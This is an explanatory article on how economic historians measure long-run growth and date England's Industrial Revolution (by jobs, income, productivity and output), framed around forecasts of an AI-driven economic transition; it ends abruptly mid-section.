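# From Farming to Industry to Information: What the Timing of the Industrial Revolution Implies for an AI Transition

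## What are agrarian, industrial and information economies, and how is their growth measured?

Economic historians often describe the long run as a sequence of economies that differ in what most people work at. For most of the last ten thousand years, that was farming. From the eighteenth century on, first Britain and then western Europe and North America moved to machines and coal, a change historians call the Industrial Revolution. In the second half of the twentieth century, the richest countries moved towards work with information. Many forecasters now expect a further move to an intelligence-based economy, in which AI systems do most of the mental work of production, and they infer its date, speed or size partly from the earlier transitions. Those inferences rest on a few concepts and on data that quickly become less reliable further back in time.

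### Three kinds of economy

In an agrarian economy, most people work in farming and land limits output. Food, wool, firewood and fodder for draught animals all need land, so once a country has ploughed its good fields, extra workers add little to the harvest.

In an industrial economy, manufacturing, machines and fossil energy produce a large and growing share of output. Coal comes from an underground stock rather than each year's growth of trees, so land limits output less. Output then depends mostly on how many machines a country has built and how good they are.

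In an information economy, most workers produce, process or distribute information, as clerks, teachers, accountants and programmers do. The scarce input is plausibly skilled people's time, though this claim is looser than the one about land.

The United States moved from an agrarian to an industrial to an information economy within two centuries. The shares below, in per cent of the labour force, are the sociologist James Beniger's figures, as reproduced in *Composition of the U.S. Labor Force over History*.

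| Year | Farming | Industry | Other services | Information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1800 | 87.2 | 1.4 | 11.3 | 0.2 |
| 1840 | 58.8 | 24.4 | 12.7 | 4.1 |
| 1860 | 40.6 | 37.0 | 16.6 | 5.8 |
| 1900 | 35.3 | 26.8 | 25.1 | 12.8 |
| 1940 | 15.4 | 37.2 | 22.5 | 24.9 |
| 1950 | 11.9 | 38.3 | 19.0 | 30.8 |
| 1960 | 6.0 | 34.8 | 17.2 | 42.0 |
| 1980 | 2.1 | 22.5 | 28.8 | 46.6 |

Information work had become the largest category of employment by 1960, the usual rough date for the start of the American information economy. But it never reached half of the workforce in these data, so by the strict definition the United States had not quite become an information economy by 1980. The count is also generous, because it includes office staff at firms that make something else, such as a payroll clerk at a steelworks. Industry never employed more than 38.3 per cent of the workforce, so "industrial" describes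 how an economy produces things better than it describes the typical person's work.

Shaw-Taylor (2024), in *How important was agriculture before and during the Industrial Revolution?*, estimated that farming employed 78 per cent of men in England and Wales in 1381, 64 per cent in 1601, 47 per cent in 1701, 28 per cent in 1851 and 11 per cent in 1911. The figures for 1600 to 1800 rely on more than a million wills and inventories of dead people's goods. Farmers were 20 times as likely as labourers to leave such a document. The project measured this bias in parishes that also had baptism registers, which cover both rich and poor, and used the result to correct the whole set.

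Men in England and Wales moved from farming into making goods before factories arrived. Shaw-Taylor (2025), in *When did England and Wales industrialise?*, put the share of men making physical products (including village blacksmiths and home weavers) at just under 17 per cent in 1381, 30 per cent in 1601 and 43 per cent in 1701, after which it barely changed until 1900. After about 1750, each of these men could make more because mechanised factories replaced hand tools. The conventional dates for the Industrial Revolution, 1750 to 1850, are based on this mechanisation, while historians who focus on the workforce prefer an earlier start.

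### Output, income and productivity

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of everything a country produces in a year. Dividing it by the population gives GDP per capita, the standard rough measure of average income, and adding up every country's GDP gives gross world product. These measures are useful for long-run comparisons only if they are adjusted for price changes, so long-run series use "international dollars", which value the same basket of goods equally in every place and year. An income of 400 dollars in 1990 international dollars could buy what 400 dollars bought in the United States in 1990.

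This works well for long-standing goods such as bread but badly for newer ones. In *Estimates of World GDP, One Million B.C.*, Bradford De Long (1998) guessed that about three-quarters of world spending in his day went on kinds of goods that nobody could buy in 1800. He therefore published one series that multiplies growth since 1800 by an extra factor of four and another that does not. World output grows 234-fold between 1800 and 2000 in the first and 59-fold in the second. De Long called the factor somewhat arbitrary, and most later users choose the series without it.

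Output can grow because a country uses more labour, capital or land, or because it gets more out of what it has. Productivity growth, in the sense economists attach to "total factor productivity", is the second part, and they find it by subtraction:

productivity growth = output growth − (capital's share of income × capital growth) − (labour's share × labour growth)

Suppose output grows by 3 per cent, capital by 3 per cent and labour by 1 per cent, and capital earns a third of all income. Capital then contributes 1 percentage point of growth and labour 0.67, which leaves 1.33 points of productivity growth. For a farming economy, the calculation also includes land. Because productivity growth is calculated as a remainder, it includes every error in the other terms. Labour productivity, or output per worker, is a cruder measure that also rises when workers get more machines.

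A general-purpose technology, such as steam or electricity, spreads across the economy and prompts further inventions, whereas most inventions raise productivity in only one trade. Its benefits may come late. In the model in *A Time to Sow and a Time to Reap*, by the economists Elhanan Helpman and Manuel Trajtenberg, each new general-purpose technology needs complementary inputs before it is worth much, so firms first invest in those. Output and productivity grow slowly or even fall during that phase, and growth picks up only once enough of the complements exist. People now often cite the model in arguments about delay, though Helpman and Trajtenberg suggested only that it might fit the record of electrification, and perhaps that of computers.

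### Growth rates and doubling times

A quantity that grows by a fixed percentage each year doubles at fixed intervals. If the yearly growth rate is g, written as a decimal, the doubling time is ln 2 / ln(1 + g) years, which is close to 70 divided by the percentage rate when the rate is small.

- At 0.1 per cent a year, doubling takes about 693 years.
- At 1 per cent it takes about 70 years.
- At 3 per cent it takes about 23 years.

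These choices reflect historical estimates. Newberry (2023), in *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history?*, gives 0.1 per cent as the typical yearly growth of world population in the farming era and about 1 per cent as typical since the Industrial Revolution. World output in De Long's series without the extra factor grew by about 3.3 per cent a year between 1975 and 2000. In the time a quantity growing at the slowest of the three rates takes to double once, one growing at the fastest doubles about thirty times.

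Growth at a steady percentage is exponential, however slow it is. It makes a straight line on a chart with a logarithmic scale, where each equal step up the axis multiplies the value by the same factor. Under superexponential growth, the percentage rises as the economy gets larger, so each doubling takes less time than the last. If an economy's growth rate doubles whenever its size does, and the first doubling takes 100 years, the next takes 50, then 25, then 12.5, and all the doublings together take only 200 years. The economy would then be infinitely large, which is impossible, so growth of this kind must eventually stop or change form. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* found that De Long's figures fit a superexponential pattern better than a steady rate over the very long run, but that growth fell well behind that pattern during the twentieth century.

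### The Malthusian economy

People kept inventing things before 1750 but did not get rich. The classic explanation comes from Thomas Malthus, an English clergyman who wrote around 1800. In a Malthusian economy, population growth sooner or later cancels any gain in income per person.

Suppose a valley has 1,000 acres and 100 farm workers. Each works 10 acres and harvests 10 sacks of grain a year, which we can treat as the wage. At that wage, births equal deaths. Because land is fixed, each extra worker adds less grain than the last. We assume that the harvest rises with the square root of the number of workers, so doubling the workers raises the harvest by only 41 per cent.

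1. A better crop raises yields by a fifth, and each worker now gets 12 sacks.
2. Families eat better, more children survive, and the population grows.
3. At 120 workers each has 8.3 acres, and the wage has slipped to about 11 sacks.
4. At 144 workers each has 6.9 acres and gets 12 × √(100/144) = 10 sacks. Births match deaths again and growth stops.

The valley now produces 1,440 sacks instead of 1,000 and feeds 44 per cent more people, but they are no better off than their ancestors were. If the population grows by 0.1 per cent a year, the adjustment takes about 365 years, so several generations would enjoy some of the gain. Wages can rise lastingly only if improvements raise output faster than the population can grow, or if families stop responding to higher income by having more surviving children.

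The mechanism also runs in reverse, and England offers something like a natural experiment. The Black Death, which reached the country in 1348, killed people but left the fields intact. Broadberry (2022), in *British Economic Growth and Development*, found that GDP per capita then rose sharply until about 1400 because population fell further than output.

Researchers disagree about whether England stayed Malthusian for long afterwards. In Broadberry's series, income per person stayed roughly level from about 1400 to 1650, even though population recovered from the late fifteenth century. Income per person rose again after 1650 and kept rising after 1700 while population also grew. It grew by an average of 0.13 per cent a year from 1086 to 1700 and 0.48 per cent from 1700 to 1870. At those rates, it would double in roughly 530 years and 145 years respectively. This growth is slow, but a strictly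 Malthusian economy should show no trend in income per person.

The economic historian Gregory Clark takes the opposite view. According to *A Review of Gregory Clark's A Farewell to Alms*, his book claims that living standards were unchanging, though above bare subsistence, for the last 100,000 years. Persson (2008), in *The Malthus delusion*, called this Malthusianism "at times more evangelical than empirical" and objected that Clark dismissed income estimates because they contradicted the theory. The dispute is hard to settle because the two sides use different records.

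### Where the historical figures come from

England's records are unusually good. Broadberry starts with the Domesday Book of 1086, in which royal officials recorded each estate's yearly value to its lord, making it close to a national list of rents. From 1270, he and his co-workers could estimate output year by year. They calculate farm output by multiplying acres by yield for each crop and animals by yield for livestock. The data come from manorial accounts up to 1492, inventories of farmers' goods from 1553 to 1720, and farmers' account books after that. For the gap between 1492 and 1553, they use a statistical relationship between food consumption, prices and wages. They estimate the output of woollen cloth from trade taxes, tin from coinage dues, and iron from a list of every blast furnace. Some services left no records, so they assume that housing and domestic service grew in step with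 population.

Clark prefers to use wages as evidence. His review *A. Maddison: Contours of the World Economy 1-2030 AD* reports that an English labourer's daily wage already bought the equivalent of 7 kilograms of bread in 1209, that a farm worker's bought 9 in the 1440s, and that real wages did not rise between 1550 and 1800. Output could have risen while wages stayed flat if people worked many more days per year, but Clark sees little direct evidence that they did. He points out that if specialists cannot agree on the best-documented pre-industrial economy, nobody can claim to know the path of income in Finland or Nepal.

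The most widely used series of world income estimates began with the economist Angus Maddison, who extended his figures back to AD 1. For early dates he assumed that a sufficiently poor society lived on 400 international dollars per person a year, and of the 27 countries and regions for which he gave an income in the year 1000, 26 fall between 400 and 450. Clark called the figures before 1820 "fictions". He calculated that 400 dollars a year buys about 1,500 kilocalories of bread a day and nothing else, whereas anthropologists have recorded a median of 2,340 among hunter-gatherers and simple cultivators. More importantly for measuring growth, Maddison's data would show none between AD 1 and 1820 if he had assumed 700 dollars instead. Later estimates by other scholars, reported in Equitable Growth's *The Challenges of Updating the Contours of the World Economy*, put income at about 700 dollars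 in the Roman Empire and about 600 in ancient Mesopotamia. Clark's own alternative is no firmer. A reviewer in The New York Review of Books judged his income graph from 1000 BC onwards to be "largely made up".

Maddison's successors have improved his series where historical records exist. According to Our World in Data, the original dataset had 158 observations from before 1820 and the current one has close to 2,800, though much of the work on pre-industrial incomes still infers them from wages and the size of towns. Groningen Growth and Development Centre's *The Maddison Project* (2024) covers 169 countries and dates the acceleration of the world economy to after 1820. Average income rose by 1,271 per cent from 1820 to 2020, or about 1.3 per cent a year, an estimate that does not depend on guesses about ancient Rome.

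De Long went back much further, to one million BC, using a different method. He noticed that between 1820 and the Second World War, world population grew faster when the world was richer, with each extra percentage point of population growth corresponding to 1,165 dollars more income per person. He assumed that this link held throughout the past, as a Malthusian would expect, and used it to estimate ancient incomes from ancient population growth. He then multiplied income by population to get world output. The early part of his series therefore contains no independent evidence about income, and its long flat stretch largely restates the Malthusian assumption.

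Everything then depends on the population figures, which are less reliable than their wide use suggests. De Long took them from the economist Michael Kremer, who took most of his from a 1978 atlas by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones. Guinnane (2021), in *We Do Not Know the Population of Every Country in the World*, examined the atlas and found that for most countries the numbers before 1500 are little more than guesses. McEvedy and Jones gave 35 per cent of countries the same population growth between the years 1 and 1000. They often inferred a place's population from the kind of economy they thought it had, and they admitted that there were almost no data for Germany before the late Middle Ages. Other published series agree with theirs mostly because each compiler started from the previous one's figures. Newberry quotes error margins of 75 per cent for AD 1 and 95 per cent for 10,000 BC from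 the compilers of HYDE, a database that builds on the atlas.

McEvedy and Jones chose a lower estimate of world population in AD 1 partly because, as Guinnane quotes them, it "fits better on the sort of exponentially rising curve" that everyone expected. This is a problem for studying growth, because any curve fitted to De Long's ancient data will partly reflect that expectation.

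## When did the Industrial Revolution begin?

Economic historians place the start of England's Industrial Revolution anywhere between about 1600 and the 1850s, even though England has some of the best economic records in the world. Some of the disagreement is about the figures, but most of it arises because historians are dating different things: inventions, industrial output, average income, jobs or productivity.

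### The traditional dates

The Oxford lecturer Arnold Toynbee started his account in 1760 in *Lectures on the Industrial Revolution* (1884), and many textbooks still start around then. T. S. Ashton's short history of 1948 has the dates 1760 and 1830 in its title. George III and William IV came to the throne in those years, so the dates serve more for convenience than as a measurement of when the Industrial Revolution began and ended.

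The timing of inventions, though, fits a start date of 1760 well. Richard Arkwright patented his water-powered spinning frame and James Watt his improved steam engine in 1769, and James Hargreaves patented the spinning jenny in 1770. The number of new patents grew by about 0.5 per cent a year before 1757 and about 3.6 per cent a year afterwards, but patent counts don't show how many firms used the machines.

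The American economist Walt Rostow proposed a much shorter period. In *The Stages of Economic Growth* (1960), he argued that each industrialising country goes through a "take-off" of two or three decades, in which investment's share of national income roughly doubles and growth becomes self-sustaining. He dated Britain's take-off to 1783–1802, which would mean that Britain moved from one kind of economy to another within a single working life.

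The statistics of the time seemed to support him. The German economist Walther Hoffmann had built an index of British industrial output from 1700, which grew faster after about 1770. In 1962, Phyllis Deane and W. A. Cole published the first long set of British national income estimates, in which industrial output and income per person began to rise quickly near the end of the eighteenth century.

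### Why the sharp break shrank

An index of industrial output averages many industries, so it depends on the weight given to each. Suppose a country's industry is divided into cotton and everything else. Over 40 years, cotton output grows twentyfold and the output of everything else grows by half.

- If cotton makes up 2 per cent of output at the start, total output rises by a factor of 0.02 × 20 + 0.98 × 1.5 = 1.87, or about 1.6 per cent a year.
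- If cotton makes up 6 per cent at the start, the factor is 0.06 × 20 + 0.94 × 1.5 = 2.61, or about 2.4 per cent a year.

Raising cotton's starting weight by four percentage points therefore raises the growth rate of total output by half. It is easy to get the starting weight wrong because cotton's share changes so much over the period. If cotton starts at 2 per cent of output, it ends at 21 per cent. A historian who applied that closing share to the opening year would conclude that total output had grown more than fivefold.

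Between 1770 and 1815, British cotton output grew about 23-fold and iron output 4.5-fold, while most other industries grew by between 40 and 200 per cent. Hoffmann had no data for many industries, so he assumed they grew as fast as the average of those he could measure. This doubled the effective weight of cotton and iron, from 6 to 12 per cent each. Deane and Cole gave too much weight to overseas trade and credited British technology with export booms that came partly from wars and population growth in the colonies.

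C. Knick Harley published a corrected index of industrial output in 1982, and Nicholas Crafts published his own revised estimates in 1983 and 1985. Harley's index grew by only 1.5 to 1.7 per cent a year from 1770 to 1815, and by about 3 per cent a year from 1815 to 1841. His figures implied that income per person rose by roughly 0.3 per cent a year in the earlier period and 0.9 per cent in the later one. Slower growth after 1770 also means that Britain must have been richer in the mid-eighteenth century than Deane and Cole had believed, so some of the growth they placed in the Industrial Revolution must have happened before it.

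Crafts and Harley still thought British growth between 1750 and 1850 was exceptional for its time, but they rejected the idea that it rose sharply within one generation because of inventions in manufacturing.

Their critics had reasonable complaints. Maxine Berg and Pat Hudson pointed out in 1992 that the estimates left out industries that changed a great deal, such as glass, pottery and chemicals, and that Crafts had assumed services grew no faster than industry. Small firms that left few records may also have done much of the innovating. All these errors would make the estimates too low. Peter Temin added that Britain exported everything from silverware to soap, which would be odd if only cotton and iron had improved. Crafts and Harley replied with a trade model in which a country with a fast-growing population and limited farmland exports a wide range of manufactures anyway. The model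 shows that Britain's exports are compatible with slow growth outside cotton and iron, but it doesn't show that this growth was slow.

### Dating by average income

In the long series that Broadberry and his co-workers built, income per person grew by 0.13 per cent a year before 1700 and by 0.48 per cent a year between 1700 and 1870, which is nearly four times as fast but still slow. Growth in the first half of the nineteenth century was even slightly slower than in the decades after the Black Death or after the Civil War of the 1640s. Broadberry concluded that the Industrial Revolution had less to do with the economy growing faster than with it shrinking less often, since bad years became rarer and milder after 1700.

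The series is weaker evidence on dating than it looks, for two reasons. It covers England up to 1700 and all of Great Britain afterwards, so the territory changes in the same year that separates the two averages. Its industrial part after 1700 also builds on Crafts and Harley's index, so its broad agreement with their finding of slow growth is not an independent check on that finding.

Averages over several centuries also hide when the growth came. Crafts and Mills (2017), in *Six Centuries of British Economic Growth*, fitted straight lines to the logarithm of Broadberry's income series, starting a new line wherever the slope changed. Apart from a jump in income at the Black Death, they found four phases.

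| Period | Growth of income per person, per cent a year |
|---|---|
| Before 1663 | 0.03 |
| 1663–1707 | 0.84 |
| 1707–1822 | 0.27 |
| After 1822 | 1.03 |

Crafts and Mills find one acceleration in the 1660s and a more lasting one in the 1820s, but they chose the break years by eye, guided by Broadberry's own account, and then checked that nearby years fitted no better. They also cite a study by David Greasley and colleagues, who allowed only two breaks, extended the data to 2011, and got 1582 and 1853. Thomas Philippon's breaks, near 1650 and 1830, are closer to those of Crafts and Mills. Much the same data can therefore give first breaks 80 years apart, depending on how many breaks the statistician allows and when the data end.

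Goldstone (2021), in *Dating the Great Divergence*, argued that no growth before 1750, and perhaps none before 1800, should count as modern growth, which he defined as a sustained rise in income per person while population also rises. He divided Broadberry's series into half-centuries and found none before 1750 that met this definition. Nearly all of the earlier growth came in 1350–1400, at 0.57 per cent a year, and in 1650–1700, at 0.79 per cent a year, and population fell in both periods. Income per person rose by 135 per cent between 1270 and 1750, but without those two periods it would have risen by 12.4 per cent.

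Goldstone uses Holland to warn against reading too much into a few decades of growth. Holland's income per person rose by about 56 per cent between the 1540s and the 1590s, while its population grew by 37 per cent. Those five decades pass his test, and an observer in 1590 might well have thought that modern growth had arrived. Yet in 1800–07, Dutch income per person was only 4.4 per cent higher than in the 1590s. Goldstone calls such an episode an "efflorescence", in which a cluster of innovations spreads through the economy and raises income for a few decades, but no new cluster follows.

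Goldstone reads England's growth after 1650 the same way. English weavers had found a large foreign market for the "new draperies", lighter cloths that mixed wool with other fibres, and industrial output per person rose by 73 per cent in 50 years, but by only 8.6 per cent in the next 50. He also calculated that if the population had kept growing at its earlier rate of about 0.6 per cent a year, the gain in income per person from 1650 to 1700 would have almost disappeared. This calculation seems too harsh, because it counts the extra people but leaves out what they would have produced.

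His argument about the years after 1750 is stronger. Broadberry's series has farm output growing by 0.93 per cent a year between the 1750s and the 1800s, faster than population. Three other sets of estimates, by Robert Allen, by Gregory Clark, and by Alessandro Nuvolari and Mattia Ricci, instead have farm output per person falling by between about 25 and 35 per cent in the second half of the century. Studies of recruits' heights also point to worse nutrition. Broadberry's figures imply that the average Briton ate 84 pounds of home-produced meat a year in the 1800s, about as much as the beef and pork that the average person in China ate in 2018. (That comparison is loose, because it leaves out Chinese poultry and mutton.)

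When Goldstone replaced Broadberry's figures for farm output with a 25 per cent fall per person, estimated growth in income per person between the 1750s and the 1800s dropped from 0.39 to 0.20 per cent a year, about the same as the average from the 1270s to the 1700s. Industry and services still grew by nearly 1.5 per cent a year in this calculation, which was new, but they were too small a part of the economy to raise average income much while the population was growing fast. By his test, modern growth starts around 1800.

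### Dating by jobs

A count of workers gives a much earlier date. *Economies Past* (2024) places the main shift of workers from farming to making goods between 1600 and 1700, not in the conventional 1750 to 1850. After 1700, as the earlier figures showed, the share of men making goods hardly changed. Both the summary in *Economies Past* and those earlier figures come from a project that Tony Wrigley and Leigh Shaw-Taylor started in 2003 (Shaw-Taylor 2024, *Was the economy backward before the Industrial Revolution?*). It now draws on more than 160 million records (University of Cambridge, *‘Nation of makers’*).

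Farming had been losing workers for longer than that, but the share of men working in it fell more in the seventeenth century than in the previous 220 years. In a separate 2018 estimate, Patrick Wallis, Justin Colson and David Chilosi found that the share of workers in agriculture was stable in the sixteenth century and began a long decline around 1600.

These counts are probably the best evidence on what people did for a living, but they don't measure how much each worker produced. A man weaving by hand in his cottage counts the same as a man tending several power looms. The long-run shares also cover only men, so they leave out the women who did most of the hand spinning, one of the first trades to be mechanised. The seventeenth century is therefore a good date for the shift in employment but not for mechanisation.

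### Dating by productivity

Plague can change wages and income per person without any change in productivity. Pay rose after the Black Death, for example, although farming methods had not improved. In *When Did Growth Begin?* (*Quarterly Journal of Economics*, 2025), Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson tried to remove this effect and date the start of productivity growth.

Their simplest model has one equation for the real wage:

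W = (1 − α) × A × (Z / L)^α

Here W is the daily wage after adjusting for prices, A is productivity, Z is the fixed amount of land, and L is the number of workers. The exponent α measures how much land matters. The larger it is, the faster wages fall as more people crowd onto the same fields. (The valley in the earlier example, where the harvest rose with the square root of the number of workers, has α = 0.5.) In logarithms, the equation becomes

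log W = constant + log A − α × log L

Anyone who knows wages, population and α can then find productivity by subtraction.

England's population fell by half between 1300 and 1450, mostly because of plague, and real wages rose a great deal. Population then recovered and wages fell back. By 1630, both were almost exactly where they had been in 1300. If productivity had grown in the meantime, the same number of workers on the same land would have earned more. After 1630, population and wages both rose above the path they had followed until then, so productivity must have been growing.

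Bouscasse and colleagues needed a value for α to turn this into numbers. A plain statistical fit of wages against population won't provide one, because in a Malthusian economy better technology raises wages and then population, which obscures the effect of population on wages. They therefore used the Black Death, which cut the population for reasons unrelated to technology. Comparing the 1340s with the 1360s gave α = 0.70. They skipped the 1350s because a law of 1351 capped wages at their pre-plague level. With that value of α, halving the population raises wages by about 62 per cent without any technical progress. As a check, they also estimated α from a full model of wages and population over the whole period, and their productivity series hardly changed.

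They then let the growth rate of productivity change once, at an unknown date between 1550 and 1800. The most likely decade for the change was 1600–1609, closely followed by the 1610s and 1620s, but the spread was fairly wide. In the simple model, there was a 60 per cent chance that the change came before 1640 and a 73 per cent chance that it came before 1680.

Published estimates put productivity growth at zero from 1250 to 1600, 2 per cent a decade from 1600 to 1800, and 5 per cent a decade from 1810 to 1860. Productivity would take about 350 years to double at 2 per cent a decade, and about 140 years at 5 per cent. The 1810 date for the later speed-up was fixed in advance to represent the Industrial Revolution, rather than estimated from the data.

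Productivity growth could start half a century before Broadberry's new phase of income growth because England's population kept rising until around 1650, which spread the early gains among more people. Changes in working time may also explain why daily wages fell between 1450 and 1600 while Broadberry's estimate of income per person stayed level. Jane Humphries and Jacob Weisdorf estimate that people worked far fewer days after the Black Death and gradually returned to the old number by the early seventeenth century. If so, people made up for lower daily wages by working more days. When Bouscasse and colleagues included these estimates, their figure for productivity growth rose to 3 per cent per decade before 1800 and 6 per cent per decade afterwards, and the start date stayed at 1600.

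### The falling importance of land

The British economy grew much faster after 1800 than productivity growth of 5 per cent a decade would suggest. Bouscasse and colleagues attribute much of the difference to structural change, in particular to land becoming less important.

Coal was the main reason land became less important in production, since coal supplied energy without using farmland or forest. In England and Wales, it provided 84 petajoules in 1700 and 1,689 in 1850, while all other sources together rose only from 85 to 146, according to figures by Wrigley that Bouscasse and colleagues reproduce. To represent this, they allowed α, which measures land's importance in production, to change after 1760, and they used rents to measure the change. Population and the capital stock both grew enormously after 1760, so landlords could have charged far more if land had still been as important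 as before, but rents rose only modestly. In their main model, which includes capital, α falls from 0.54 before the Industrial Revolution to 0.29 by 1860.

This has a large effect on measured productivity. Suppose population doubles over 50 years and real wages still rise by 10 per cent. To keep the arithmetic simple, ignore capital and hold α constant within each case.

1. With α = 0.54, doubling the number of workers would by itself cut wages by 31 per cent. To explain a 10 per cent rise, productivity must have grown by 60 per cent, or about 10 per cent a decade.
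2. With α = 0.29, the extra workers would cut wages by only 18 per cent. Productivity needs to have grown by 35 per cent, or about 6 per cent a decade.

The full calculation is more complicated because α changes over time, and the usual definition of productivity only works when α is constant. The calculation instead uses an index that measures how much more the new methods would produce than the old ones from the same land, labour and capital. The index is the geometric average of two such comparisons, one using the earlier year's inputs and the other using the later year's.

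Their drafts show how much depends on this choice.

| Version | Growth per decade from 1600 | Growth per decade after the later break | Role of land | Productivity in 1850 compared with 1500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2021 | 4% (to 1810) | 18% (from 1810) | Fixed | About 440% higher |
| March 2023 | 3% (to 1760) | 6% (1770–1860) | Falls after 1760 | About 130% higher |
| 2025 article | 2% (to 1800) | 5% (1810–1860) | Falls after 1760 | 95% higher |

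The main model in Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2021) contained only land and labour, and kept land's share constant from 1250 to 1860. They concluded that the Industrial Revolution really was revolutionary, and that their results were closer to Deane and Cole's than to Crafts and Harley's. The model in Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2023) included capital and let land's share fall, and its estimate of growth after the break was a third of the 2021 figure. In a short essay for general readers, Steinsson gave another pair of growth rates, 3 per cent a decade after 1600 and 4 per cent between 1760 and 1860, and called the speed-up minimal.

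In the September 2024 revision, Bouscasse and colleagues report growth after 1810 of 19 per cent a decade with land and labour only, and 16 per cent with capital added. When they allow land's importance to fall, growth after 1800 drops to 5 per cent. Most of the drop therefore comes from the treatment of land rather than the addition of capital. The small remaining difference between 2023 and 2025 is probably due to working time. The 2023 draft counted changes in days worked, but the article's main estimate does not, and the later version that counts them gives 3 and 6 per cent again.

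Output, wages and population grew just as fast in the nineteenth century under the 5 per cent estimate as under the 18 per cent one. The researchers reclassified part of that growth from productivity to the declining importance of land, and they acknowledge that the classification depends on how detailed a model one considers. The 5 per cent figure is therefore not evidence that little happened after 1800.

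The start date of around 1600 is much more robust. It appears in all three versions and barely changes when they use the wages of farm workers or craftsmen instead of builders, or Broadberry's population figures for the years before 1540. It is harder to check the model's assumption that workers earned what their labour added to output, which is doubtful for a country that still had serfs in 1300. Constant underpayment wouldn't affect the result, but if employers gradually lost their power to underpay, the model would count the change as productivity growth. Bouscasse and colleagues think this happened slowly enough for the bias to be small.

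The main alternative is Clark's own productivity series, in which England was no more productive in the mid-nineteenth century than in the fifteenth. This is hard to believe, because Allen estimates that productivity in farming alone rose by 162 per cent between 1500 and 1850. Clark himself could not explain the swings in his series except as measurement error, and a better-known version from 2010 contained a mistake that produced a false drop of more than 20 per cent in the 1540s.

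### What the choice of date does to a calculation

Other measures would add other dates. Real wages show no trend before about 1800, and from about 1500 the share of people living in towns grew faster in western Europe than elsewhere, as Bouscasse and colleagues noted in a 2022 talk. But the town figures concern Europe's lead over other continents, not the start of industry in England.

| Measure | Source | Start or main break |
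|---|---|---|
| Men's jobs | *Economies Past* | 1600–1700 |
| Productivity | Bouscasse and colleagues | 1600, with a faster phase assumed from 1810 |
| Income per person | Broadberry | About 1650 |
| Income per person, by fitted trend | Crafts and Mills | 1663 and 1822 |
| Number of patents | Patent records | 1757 |
| Inventions and factories | Toynbee, Ashton | 1760 |
| Industrial output | Hoffmann, Deane and Cole | About 1770 to 1800 |
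| Take-off | Rostow | 1783 |
| Income per person rising along with population | Goldstone | About 1800 |
| Income per person, with two breaks allowed | Greasley and colleagues | 1582 and 1853 |

Calculations about the timing of economic transitions usually need a single year for the start of the industrial economy. Suppose that farming began around 10,000 BC and the information economy around 1960. Moving the industrial start from 1600 to 1853 lengthens the farming era by only about 2 per cent, but it cuts the industrial era from 360 years to 107. The ratio of the farming era's length to the industrial era's rises from about 32 to about 110. With Toynbee's date of 1760, the ratio is about 59. A forecaster who expects the next era to be shorter by the same factor therefore gets a very different answer from each date.

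Estimates of how long the transition took in Britain vary even more. Rostow's take-off lasted 19 years. But if the transition began when productivity started growing around 1600 and ended when total output grew fastest, which Crafts and Mills put at 1857, it lasted more than 250 years.

Dating every transition by the same measure would help, but the dates would still depend on the country chosen. Measured by jobs, England's industrial economy began in the seventeenth century, about 300 years before the American information economy began in 1960. In the United States, industry overtook farming in jobs sometime between 1900 and 1940, so the industrial era there lasted only 20 to 60 years.

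## Why is its onset treated as a turning point if growth was slow at first?

Broadberry and Wallis (2017), in *Growing, Shrinking and Long Run Economic Performance*, estimate that British income per person grew by 0.43 per cent a year in 1750–1800 and 0.79 per cent in 1800–70. Eighteen countries in Europe and the New World averaged 2.55 per cent between 1950 and 2008, so by modern standards Britain barely grew during its Industrial Revolution. Most economic historians nevertheless call it the largest economic change since people took up farming, mainly because growth then continued for two centuries, survived a huge rise in population, and spread to other countries.

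### Growth that did not stop

The economist Simon Kuznets used the term "modern economic growth" for a sustained rise in income per person, usually with a growing population and a large movement of workers out of farming. The historian Peer Vries adds that this growth must come from people continually adopting innovations in many areas, including energy, materials, transport and the organisation of work, so a boom in cotton and iron or a single jump in productivity doesn't qualify. Goldstone (2015) endorses this condition in *Why and where did modern economic growth begin?*

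Many earlier periods of growth fail to meet this definition only because they ended. Goldstone (2002), in *Efflorescences and economic growth in world history*, pointed to medieval Europe, Golden Age Holland and Qing China, where population, living standards and towns all grew while technology improved. Ironworkers in Song China smelted with coke some seven hundred years before Abraham Darby did so at Coalbrookdale, yet no industrial economy followed. In Italy, income per person grew by 0.28 per cent a year in the half-century after the Black Death, then fell in each half-century between 1450 and 1600.

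Holland is the most instructive case because it grew faster than Britain for longer than a typical lifetime. The figures below, which Broadberry and Wallis compiled from other historians' work, are in per cent a year. They count workers' skills as an input, so they show lower productivity growth than most other estimates.

| Country and period | Growth of total output | Productivity growth |
|---|---|---|
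| Holland, 1540–1620 | 1.92 | 0.64 |
| Holland, 1620–65 | −0.18 | −1.04 |
| Holland, 1665–1720 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Holland, 1720–1800 | 0.04 | 0.09 |
| Britain, 1760–80 | 0.60 | 0.05 |
| Britain, 1780–1831 | 1.70 | 0.20 |
| Britain, 1831–73 | 2.40 | 0.35 |

Dutch output more than quadrupled in the 80 years to 1620, and productivity grew about three times as fast as it did in Britain between 1780 and 1831. But by 1665, Dutch productivity had fallen to within about 4 per cent of its 1540 level. Measurement error probably explains some of this steep fall, but growth almost certainly stopped, since output rose by only about 8 per cent over the next 135 years. An economist who had seen only the first 50 years of each boom would have had no reason to expect Britain's to last and the Dutch one to end.

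### More people with higher incomes

The British spurt of 1650–1700 came while the population was falling, but after 1750 births rose, deaths fell, and the population grew very fast. Between 1800 and 1870, total output grew by 2.07 per cent a year and income per person by 0.79 per cent, which implies that the population grew by nearly 1.3 per cent a year. Over those 70 years, the population multiplied by about 2.4 and income per person rose by about 74 per cent. In the imaginary valley described earlier, the same population increase would have cut the wage by more than a third.

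The British also did not get richer by having fewer children, since the birth rate began its long fall only in the 1870s, when growth in income per person was slowing.

In Britain and the countries that followed it, income and population kept rising for far more than a few decades, and income grew faster in the second century than in the first. A few decades of growth would have been weak evidence of a turning point, since Holland's boom had also raised both.

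### Fewer and milder bad years

Most explanations of the Industrial Revolution try to explain why good years got better. Broadberry and Wallis (2025), in *Growing, Shrinking, and Long-Run Economic Performance*, argue that this is mostly the wrong question, because economies improved chiefly by shrinking less. They split long-run growth into two parts:

long-run growth = (share of years with growth × average growth in those years) + (share of years with shrinking × average change in those years)

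Income per person can start to grow over the long run because bad years become less severe, even if good years get no better. Suppose it rises by 3 per cent one year and falls by 3 per cent the next, and keeps alternating. After a century it is slightly lower than at the start. If it falls by only 2 per cent in the bad years, it ends the century about 60 per cent higher than it began.

Their figures for Britain show something similar.

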